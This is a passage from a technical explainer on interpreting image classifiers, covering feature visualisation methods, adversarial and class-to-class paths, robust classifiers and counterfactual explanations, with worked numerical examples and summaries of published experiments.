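Yosinski and colleagues chose how strongly to apply each function by trying 300 random combinations and keeping four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. In their gorilla pictures, one combination gives fine detail, another soft shapes, and another only sparse outlines of the important parts, all from the same network and the same logit.

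The settings were chosen because they produced recognisable pictures, so the pictures' being recognisable is weaker evidence than it seems. But decay and blur contain no information about any class, so if the same settings give a gorilla for one logit and a beetle for another, the difference must come from the classifier. Some of the beetles had coherent structure more than 100 pixels across, which suggests that the network had learned more than small patches of texture.

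### DeepDream and random transformations

In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka at Google introduced jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each optimisation step. A pattern that raises the score only when it lines up exactly with the network's internal grid tends to cancel out over many shifts. Their class images sometimes contained unexpected things, such as arms attached to dumbbells.

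The same work led to DeepDream, which usually starts from a photograph and maximises the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer. The derivative of a² is 2a times the derivative of a, so a unit with an activation of 5 gets ten times the weight of a unit with an activation of 0.5. This strengthens whatever the layer already responds to, so a cloud that slightly resembles a dog can turn into a dog. A DeepDream picture shows features the layer can detect, but it isn't a class image because the objective doesn't include a class score.

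Olah and colleagues used more transformations. At each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The gradient then favours patterns that keep their effect under all these changes. This is reasonable for objects, which can appear anywhere in a photograph, but it would suppress a cue that depends on an exact position, such as a faint mark that a scanner always leaves on the same pixels.

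### Fourier parameters

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cover the whole picture to fine ones that change from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues optimised the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, and scaled the waves so that broad ones, which are strong in photographs, were easier to change. They also separated colours that usually vary together.

With plain gradient steps, multiplying a wave's parameter by a factor w makes the wave change w² times as fast. If w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, the broad wave changes 100 times as much for the same derivative. The program can still reach every image it could before, but it takes a different route and may end at a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the change of parameters only speeds up the search or also selects smoother images. When they turned off the other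 constraints, the change seemed to reduce fine noise.

### Learned image generators

A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second network, the generator, can produce. The generator learns from photographs to turn a short list of numbers into an image. The program passes the gradient back through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to the list of numbers, which it adjusts to raise the class score.

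The results can look almost like photographs, but Olah and colleagues point out that it may be unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator. If the classifier responds only to fur, a generator trained on photographs of dogs may still add four legs. An image made without a generator might show only fur, which would look worse but reflect the classifier's features more accurately.

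### MACO's fixed spectrum

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier method of 2017 failed on newer networks, no matter how many transformations they added. For a vision transformer, a type of network common by then, the method produced class images with far more fine detail than photographs have.

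MACO describes each wave that makes up an image by its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its crests lie). It fixes every magnitude at the average over ImageNet and changes only the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, because edges appear where the crests of many waves line up. The only random transformations MACO needs are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

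The drawback is that all class images must have the same mixture of broad and fine detail. A clear sky and a page of text have very different mixtures, and MACO can't match both. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious cue may require an image with an unnatural spectrum. For example, MACO could miss a fine grid printed over all the training pictures of one class.

Six other classifiers were tested on whether they gave the images the intended class. For images made from a ResNet, a widely used type of network, they did so 82–97% of the time with MACO and 20–64% with the older Fourier method. This is good evidence that MACO's images contain features that many classifiers share, but not that they show what is peculiar to one classifier. An image of an unusual cue would probably do worse on this test.

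In another comparison, removing the crops and noise raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7 but moved the images further from real photographs of the class, as measured inside the network. So the most natural-looking images don't have the highest scores, and anyone making a class image has to decide how much of the score to give up for a more natural look.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Instead of maximising the score, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records how strongly each channel responds to a set of real photographs of a class, then adjusts an image until it produces a similar distribution of responses in several layers. This discourages repetition, because a picture with twenty dog faces would activate the face channels too often. The resulting images are much clearer than MACO's on recent networks. But if most photographs of a bird contain grass, matching their responses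 will favour grass even if the grass has no effect on the bird logit. When visualising units inside the network, *VITAL* addresses this by weighting each response by its estimated relevance to the unit.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) builds an image as a sum of layers, from a single coloured pixel stretched over the whole picture up to 224 by 224 pixels. It optimises all the layers together, so a step can change a large area as easily as a small one. The method raises the similarity between the image and a written description, as measured by several versions of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The images have roughly the same balance of broad and fine detail as photographs, although the method uses no generator.

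MACO is still in use. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a classifier's decisions in phrases such as "sandy-colored plumage", and uses MACO to check that the internal direction matching a phrase produces the colour and texture described. However, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints can introduce biases from outside the network. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) makes class images for tissue and cancer classifiers, but cautions that the images depend on the optimisation settings as well as the network and don't faithfully reconstruct how the network decides.

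### How large the set of high-scoring images is

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied the results of gradient ascent can be. They started from a noise image, with each pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and followed the gradient of a class's log probability. After each step they clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, and they stopped when the class's probability passed 0.9. They repeated this from many noise images and estimated the dimension of the set of resulting images in two ways.

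The first measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the collection along its principal directions, which are perpendicular to each other:

d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3. If one direction has a variance of 10 and nine others have 0.1 each, d is only about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line.

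The second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In 20 dimensions, the second distance is typically about 3.5% larger than the first, while in 500 dimensions it is about 0.14% larger. With a limited number of images, this measure underestimates high dimensions, so its results for the classifiers are lower bounds.

The table gives the participation ratios.

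| Network and images | Pixel values per image | Natural images of a class | Images from gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10–11 | about 2,650 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The second measure also showed a large gap for the standard CIFAR-10 network, with values of at least 500 for images from gradient ascent and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues stopped gradient ascent at a probability of 0.8 and used only the participation ratio, because the method needed so much computation.

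CLIP has no fixed classes, so the experiment used gradient ascent to raise the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" until it passed 0.6. Real photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a matching phrase, and noise reaches about 0.25. Gradient ascent also passed the threshold for a control string of random letters, and the dimension was indistinguishable from that for real phrases. All the images looked like noise. Reaching a high score by gradient ascent therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything about what the text means.

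These figures partly reflect the sampling method. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, and with a standard network the program had to move each noise image only a short distance before the probability passed 0.9. The finished images therefore kept most of their starting variation, and another way of sampling might give a lower figure. The short distance also means that a high-scoring image lies close to almost any starting point. Starting from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances than starting from noise.

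### Eighteen networks compared

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after strong attacks. These attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The dimension tended to be lower for networks with higher robust accuracy. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above the 10 or so for natural images. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

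Only the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks gave recognisable images. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable images, and its ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000. The optimisation started from noise and used no blur, Fourier parameters or generator, so the recognisable shapes must come from the classifiers.

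Salvatore and colleagues think the high dimension is the underlying cause of adversarial examples. The comparison can't establish this by itself, because it shows a correlation across existing networks that also differ in design and training data. The search procedure also varied slightly, because some of the more robust networks needed added noise or momentum for it to succeed.

For a standard classifier, a class image is one of a vast number that optimisation could produce, and the starting image and constraints largely determine which one a person sees. The image shows that a pattern can raise the score, but not that the classifier needs that pattern or responds to it in ordinary photographs. If a cue is missing from the image, that is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

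### Several starts and a diversity term

Making several class images from different starting images is a simple precaution, because a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an accident of one run. Nguyen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only 1/255 of the brightness range to the average ImageNet picture, and different draws of this noise led to visibly different images. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), too, the results depend heavily on the initial image.

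Different random starting images may still all lead to the same view of a class. A dog classifier should recognise both a close-up of a face and a whole dog from the side, but the optimisation may keep producing faces. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) starts from averages of training images instead, so that different runs can show different views of a class.

Olah and colleagues instead optimise several images together and penalise them for being alike. For each image they compute a table G, whose entries record how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same places. They then maximise

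Σₖ S(xₖ) − β Σₖ Σₘ≠ₖ cos(Gₖ, Gₘ)

where S is the score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the cosine is 1 when two tables have the same pattern. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, similarly search for a batch of images that all activate a unit strongly while differing as much as possible.

In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, the diversity term corrected a mistake. A single optimised image for a unit inside a network seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported the fur interpretation, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

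The diversity term can also cause errors by adding unrelated details or separating the images in unnatural ways. And since all the images in a batch use the same constraints, a feature they share could still come from the blur or the fixed spectrum. Checking for that requires changing the constraints as well, as Yosinski and colleagues did for their four styles of gorilla image.

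## Paths from one class to another in pixel space

The appearance of a class image depends largely on the starting image. A class path starts from a real photograph, so a person can compare every frame with an image whose contents they know. The comparison shows a change that was enough to alter the classifier's decision. With most classifiers, however, the decision changes before a person can see any difference.

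### The procedure

Suppose the photograph x₀ shows class B and the path should lead to class A. The program takes the difference between the two logits, D(x) = S_A(x) − S_B(x), computes its input gradient, and repeats

x ← P(x + η∇D(x))

Here η is the step size. P sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so that the result is still an image. If x is further than a chosen distance ε from x₀, P also shortens the change to length ε. The distance is usually the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, though some researchers cap each pixel's change instead. The program saves the image after every step as a frame. This procedure is projected gradient descent, the usual method for making adversarial examples, and a class path differs mainly in allowing a much larger ε.

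In the four-pixel classifier, every pixel starts at 0.5, which gives a logit difference of −0.5. The gradient of the logit difference is (1, −2, 0, 0) everywhere. The table shows a path with η = 0.1 and no limit on the total change. Pixels 3 and 4 stay at 0.5.

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Logit of A minus logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
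| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The first step lands exactly on the boundary between the classes, at (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5). From the third step on, pixel 2 is already black, so only pixel 1 can still raise the score.

A step of 0.2 times (2, 1, 0, 0) is twice as long as the first step in the table, but it does not change the decision. It leads to (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5), where both logits are 0.6 higher and A's probability is still 0.38. The two directions are perpendicular because their dot product is 2 − 2 = 0.

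Following the gradient of A's logit alone would also reach the boundary, at (0.75, 0.375, 0.5, 0.5625), but it would also brighten pixel 4, which is irrelevant to the choice between A and B. Many published paths instead increase the logarithm of A's probability. The gradient of this logarithm is A's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients. When the classifier is nearly certain of B, that average is almost entirely B's logit gradient, so the path starts in nearly the same direction as one that follows the logit difference.

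### Why a standard classifier's path looks like noise

In the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values, tiny changes that each raised the logit added about 1.5 in total. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically shifting the logit by about 0.004. *Input Attribution and Adversarial Examples*, a page of a personal technical blog, shows this contrast with a classifier of flower photographs. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction given by the gradient's sign substantially changed the output for around two thirds of the images, while random changes rarely did.

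*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial problem to show why training produces a classifier like this. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals y 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a mean of m × y, where m is tiny, and a standard deviation of 1.

With 10,000 weak features and m = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the average. Shifting every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other label is a small change compared with their normal variation, but it moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03 and makes the classifier wrong almost every time. For this classifier,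 a path from one class to the other spreads a faint change over the 10,000 weak features and need not change the strong one.

Adversarial training on the same problem gives a classifier that uses only the strong feature. It is right 95% of the time, with or without such shifts, and a path has to change the strong feature a lot to alter its output. This robustness reduces accuracy on unshifted features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this problem is right at most 19% of the time when someone shifts the features in this way. However, the example depends on the assumption that people would notice the strong feature. In photographs, a robust classifier's features only have to survive small pixel changes, so they could still be a background or a watermark.

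Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why the paths are so short. They model the images that a classifier confidently assigns to a class as an ellipsoid placed at random in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10. Two random images have an expected squared distance of 512. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions, and falls to about 50 when it has all 3,072. This agrees with the high dimensions they measured, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and standard attacks on CIFAR-10 need a distance of only 0.5. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain how short real paths are.

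A standard classifier's path can contain something recognisable if the limit on pixel changes is loose. *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, from the same blog, describes 100 steps of 0.01 per pixel value, enough to take a pixel from black to white. Gradient descent from random pixels gave an image that did not look like a flower. When the program started from a photograph of sunflowers with "tulip" as the target, it added what looks like a base and a stalk in a light part of the picture. The classifier had only a few kinds of flower to separate, and the photograph already contained plant-like shapes to build on.

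### Paths through robust classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks both normally and adversarially on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and grouped ImageNet classes. The adversarially trained, or robust, networks' gradient maps followed edges and other visible features, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling, whereas the standard networks' maps looked like noise. The researchers then changed test images to raise the loss as far as possible, without choosing a target class, and allowed much larger changes than in training. For standard networks the results looked like noisy copies of the originals, but for robust networks they often looked like images of another class.

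In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) chose the target class themselves. They trained robust classifiers on pairs of image collections (horses and zebras, apples and oranges, summer and winter landscapes) and raised the score of the other class. The paths mostly changed the colours, textures or stripes that distinguish the two. The researchers also showed randomly selected examples, so the pictures are less likely to be only the best ones.

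When they trained horse and zebra classifiers to withstand changes with a cap on each pixel, rather than a limit on the overall distance, the path did not turn the horse into a convincing zebra. They attribute this to the classifier relying on backgrounds instead of the animals. This kind of failure is useful for inspecting a classifier, because a path that changes the grass is a reason to suspect a spurious cue. Putting zebras on horse backgrounds and running the classifier again would test the suspicion.

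Both groups had used adversarial training, so the visible features could have been specific to that method. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested another method, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs. They compared a standard, an adversarially trained and a smoothed network on ImageNet, with a distance limit of 40 for each. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a distance of 40 would change each colour value by about a tenth of the range from black to white. Coherent features of the target class appeared along the paths for both robust networks but not for the standard one.

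When the smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, the path tended to produce one whole object, while at 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the picture. Raising the target's logit gave more convincing images than lowering the loss.

Kaur and colleagues estimated each gradient by averaging the gradients of the logit over 20 noisy copies of the image, which is the SmoothGrad formula. But their network had trained on noisy images and their classifier makes its decisions by averaging over such copies, so the path explains the smoothed classifier.

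The name "perceptually aligned gradient" comes from this work. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) write in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that researchers have used it both for gradient maps that highlight the relevant parts of a photograph and for gradients that add features of a class when a program changes an image by following them. A classifier could do well on one and badly on the other, because the first involves highlighting an object already in the photograph and the second involves adding features of one that is missing. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust classifiers have aligned gradients because they are less sensitive to changes that move an image off the data manifold than to changes along it.

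### What people use these paths for

Santurkar and colleagues used the same gradient steps to fill in missing parts of photographs, sharpen small images and turn rough sketches into animals. They also generated images from random blurry starts and measured them with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier gives confident and varied answers. On ImageNet, their images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real training images. But on a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that their images are partly adversarial examples, which also make other classifiers overconfident. If so, even a robust classifier's path can contain changes that raise scores without making the image more realistic. The classifier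 was only 45% accurate on ImageNet but still produced recognisable features for many classes.

Robust gradients are still in use. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to steer generated images towards a chosen class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) measures distance between images using the features of robust ImageNet networks, so the paths between classes avoid the brittle directions that ordinary pixel distance allows.

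### Training for aligned gradients

Robust training produces aligned gradients, but that doesn't establish whether alignment itself has anything to do with robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction. They trained classifiers on unaltered images and added a penalty for gradients that pointed the wrong way:

loss = classification loss + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇Sₜ(x), g(x, t))]

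The sum runs over all classes t, and g(x, t) is a target direction for turning image x into an image of class t. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points in the target direction, whatever the gradient's length.

This needs a target direction for every image and class. The three simplest choices subtract x from an arbitrary training image of the class, from the average of the class's training images, or from whichever of those images is nearest to x. The fourth uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns which direction makes a noisy image more probable. Ganz and colleagues took the direction that makes the image more probable as a member of class t and subtracted the direction that makes it more probable as an image in general. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the gradient of the log probability of the class given the image.

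The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks in the third column could move an image a total distance of up to 0.5, and those in the fourth could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean images | Distance attack | Per-value attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
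| Aligned to the nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to the diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, distance limit | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, per-value limit | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The penalty raised robustness considerably without any adversarial images in training. Raising λ made the paths look more like the target class and the classifiers more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version kept 66.0% accuracy under the distance attack, compared with 46.3% for the better adversarially trained network. Adding the penalty to adversarial training also helped, by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points.

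It is less clear that the perceptual quality of the gradients was responsible. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by looking at paths, because they had no numerical measure of it. Pointing every gradient at a single arbitrary photograph of the class gave most of the benefit under the distance attack, although one photograph is a poor guide to what a class looks like. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the gradient smoother and more consistent between images. The diffusion directions did better, which suggests the content of the target also matters.

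### Whether the noise is a cue

One could conclude that robust paths show what classifiers look for and standard paths show only a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue against the second half of this. They call a feature useful if it agrees with the label on average over the data, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change to each image:

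useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

In the artificial problem above, each weak feature has an average agreement of 0.03, which falls to −0.03 when an attacker can shift the feature by 0.06. The strong feature's agreement falls only from 0.90 to 0.84. Ilyas and colleagues claim that photographs also contain weak features like these, and that standard classifiers use them.

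Their experiment started with a standard classifier and an ordinary training set. For each image, they picked a target class at random and changed the pixels slightly until the classifier predicted that class. They then relabelled the image as the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the new labels look random. They trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

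On CIFAR-10, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On grouped ImageNet classes, it was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. From the faint changes, the new classifier must have learned something that also occurs in real cats and helps to identify them.

The changes may have left slight visible traces of the target, and Gabriel Goh, whose response Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment deals with this by giving each class a fixed target, so that all dogs, for example, receive the same wrong label. The visible features then consistently predict the wrong class, and a classifier that learned only from them would fail on clean photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Crawford, Khanna and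 colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second.

The noise in a standard classifier's path can therefore be a cue that the classifier uses but people cannot see, so a noisy path isn't necessarily a failure of the method. The 63.3% doesn't measure how much the original classifier's decision depends on such cues, because the new classifier had no other useful information to learn from.

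### When the noise belongs to one network

But some noise carries no information about the class. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that one can make adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and that a new classifier learns nothing useful from them. Crawford and colleagues, who call these examples adversarial bugs, confirmed this. Classifiers they trained on such examples reached 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the level of guessing.

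To find out how common bugs are, they trained four more networks from different random starting weights. They measured how much the four networks' average output changed between an original image and its adversarial version, then divided this by the typical change between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks respond as if the class had really changed, and a value near 0 means only the attacked network responds. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by up to 3/255, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. So very short paths often use noise peculiar to one network, while somewhat longer paths mostly use patterns that other networks have also learned.

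Crawford and colleagues also ran a simpler check, in which they altered adversarial examples with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their new class 95.1% of the time, while those made to fool one network kept it only 3.9% of the time and mostly went back to the original class. The adversarial changes were no larger than 16/255. The measure assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn much the same features, which may not be true for every type of network.

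A bug is poor evidence about how the attacked network classifies ordinary photographs, where the pattern may never occur.

### Using a robust classifier to explain a standard one

Although robust paths are much easier to read, the paths of a robust version of a classifier can't be used to explain the original, because the two have learned different features. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the standard network had 94.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and the adversarially trained one had 87.8%, so they gave different answers on at least 6% of ordinary test images. Even when they gave the same answer, they could have done so for different reasons.

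In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a training image and changed an unrelated image until a network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. The result looked like the training image when they used a robust network, but still looked like the unrelated image when they used a standard one. In their version of the experiment, Crawford and colleagues trained a new classifier on the images from the standard network, each labelled with the class of the training image it had been matched to. The classifier reached 81.5% accuracy on clean photographs, so these images held most of what a classifier needs, in a form that people can't recognise.

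Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to a model as long as the model relies on features people cannot see. Blurring the gradient, or allowing only smooth changes along the path, hides those features, but the classifier still depends on them. A robust classifier's path can be a good explanation if that classifier makes the decisions being explained.

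### Level Set Traversal

All the paths so far look for changes that alter the answer. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, look for large visible changes that leave it alone. A level set is the set of all images to which a classifier gives the same confidence for a class. Their method, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the classifier's confidence in "goose" high. Each round has five steps:

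1. Subtract the current image x from the target to get the direct route, Δ.
2. Compute g, the input gradient of the loss for "goose".
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − (g · Δ / ‖g‖²) g, and move a fraction of that distance.
4. Add a small correction in the direction that raises the confidence in "goose", with a cap on each pixel's change.
5. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below that of the original goose.

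The correction is needed because a deep network's gradient varies with the input, so even a step perpendicular to the gradient can slightly lower the confidence.

For the four-pixel classifier, suppose the source is the usual grey image and the target is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1), which the classifier assigns to A with a probability of 0.62. The direct route from source to target is (0.4, −0.3, 0, −0.4). Its component along (1, −2, 0, 0) is (0.2, −0.4, 0, 0), and removing that component leaves (0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.4). Taking this full step from the source leads to (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1), where the logit difference is still −0.5 and A's probability is still 0.38. No correction is needed because the classifier is linear.

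With four pixels, the result is still quite far from the target. A photograph with 150,528 values has 150,527 directions perpendicular to the gradient, so the method can copy nearly everything a person would notice. For a standard ResNet-50, the last image looks like a terrier, but the classifier is still highly confident that every image along the way, including the last, is a goose.

Balasubramanian and colleagues measured this using about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, with five targets for each. The table includes two networks of each type. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, and the robust networks were trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The first column of figures gives the typical difference per pixel value between the last image and the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns give the network's average confidence in the source's class for the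 source itself, along straight lines from the source to the last images, and inside triangles whose corners are the source and two last images.

| Network | Difference from target | Source | Straight lines | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

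A difference of 0.008 is about two brightness levels out of 255, so the last image for the standard ResNet-50 is almost identical to the photograph of the terrier. Making an adversarial example from the terrier could produce a similar image, but the unbroken path back to the goose is new. When Balasubramanian and colleagues drew a straight line from each ordinary adversarial example to a real image of its target class, the standard ResNet-50's confidence in that class dropped almost to zero in between. It stayed close to 1 along the lines from Level Set Traversal.

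The robust networks' last images were further from the targets and sometimes had visible traces of the source. Some pixels differed from the target by about 0.75 or more, far beyond the changes the networks were trained to resist, so the result doesn't contradict their robustness. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to large changes. The triangles support this for ResNet-50, whose average confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.83, but not for DeiT-S, whose average fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The robust DeiT-S was also less confident about the source images, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

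When a path changes the class, viewers may assume that the visible features it adds are necessary for the new class. Level Set Traversal can show otherwise, because it adds a whole terrier to the image while the classifier still outputs "goose". This matters most for robust classifiers, whose ordinary paths look so reasonable that a viewer may not think to check what other images the classifier would assign to the same class.

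The classifier still uses the terrier's features, since it recognises the original photograph, but faint changes elsewhere in the image cancel their effect on the scores. In the four-pixel example, brightening pixel 1 favours A and brightening pixel 2 favours B, and the path does both in the proportion that makes the two effects cancel. To find out whether a classifier ignores a feature, one has to change that feature alone.

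### Reading a path frame by frame

**Frame differences.** Subtracting the original photograph from each frame shows the total change so far, and subtracting the previous frame shows what the latest step changed. Both are easiest to read when grey means no change, because pixels that got brighter then look different from those that got darker. As with gradient maps, every frame needs the same scale. Tsipras and colleagues also made smooth sequences by blending the original with the last image. Each blended frame contains the same difference at a different strength, so these sequences can't show which changes came first.

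A graph of both logits shows how much each step adds evidence for the new class and how much it removes evidence for the old one, which a graph of the probability doesn't show. In the first step of the four-pixel path, A's logit rises from 0.75 to 1.15 and B's falls from 1.25 to 1.15, so four fifths of the change in the gap between them comes from new evidence for A. On a path from horse to zebra, a falling horse logit and a flat zebra logit would mean that the program was mainly removing evidence of a horse, even if a viewer mostly noticed faint stripes.

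One can also divide the change in the logit difference among the pixels, as integrated gradients do along a straight line. In the four-pixel example, pixel 1 contributes 0.1 and pixel 2 contributes 0.4 of the 0.5 change up to the boundary. As before, if the sum of the contributions is far from the real change, the steps were too long.

The two frames on either side of the point where the classifier's decision flips are the most informative, and halving the step between them a few times locates the boundary more exactly. Later changes only make the classifier more confident, which is easy to overlook with robust classifiers because the most striking frames often come long after the flip. With many classes, a third class may take the lead on the way from B to A. The earlier frames then show what changes the decision from B to the third class, and the later frames show what changes it from the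 third class to A.

Once part of a change looks like a cue, the program can apply only that part to the original photograph. If a path from horse to zebra alters both the animal and the grass, one can keep only the new grass and run the classifier again. If the answer still changes, the grass alone was enough for that photograph. One can then make the same edit to other photographs of horses, since a path describes the classifier's behaviour around a single image. For changes that look like noise, one can compare them with a random change of the same size, apply small crops and rotations, and try networks trained from other starting weights. A pattern that passes all three checks is probably a feature of the data that the classifier has learned, even if nobody can identify it.

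## Paths between classes guided by an image generator

With a standard classifier, a class path that changes pixels freely usually ends in noise that people can't interpret. Many researchers therefore allow only changes that an image generator can produce. They aim to make a counterfactual image, which is a photograph altered so that the classifier gives a different answer, to show which change mattered. Most of these methods build on a formula from work on data-protection law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have to be different for an automated decision about them to change.

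### One formula for explanations and attacks

For an original x, a model f and a wanted output y′, they look for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the output is close to y′, and the second is small when x′ is close to the original. The program raises λ in stages until the output is close enough to y′. Later methods for images mostly replace the first term with the classification loss for the target class.

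An adversarial example fits the same description, and Wachter and colleagues call it "a counterfactual by a different name". The distance d largely determines which of the two the formula gives. The table shows this for the four-pixel classifier. It gives the image on the boundary between B and A that is nearest to uniform grey under each of four distances. Pixels 3 and 4 stay at 0.5.

| Distance | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
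|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Largest single change | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by the pixel's usual variation | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Wachter and colleagues suggest trying the last distance first. The example assumes that pixel 1 usually varies by 0.2 and pixel 2 by 0.05. Because pixel 2 hardly varies in the data, changing it adds a lot to the distance, so it is unchanged in the nearest image despite its larger derivative.

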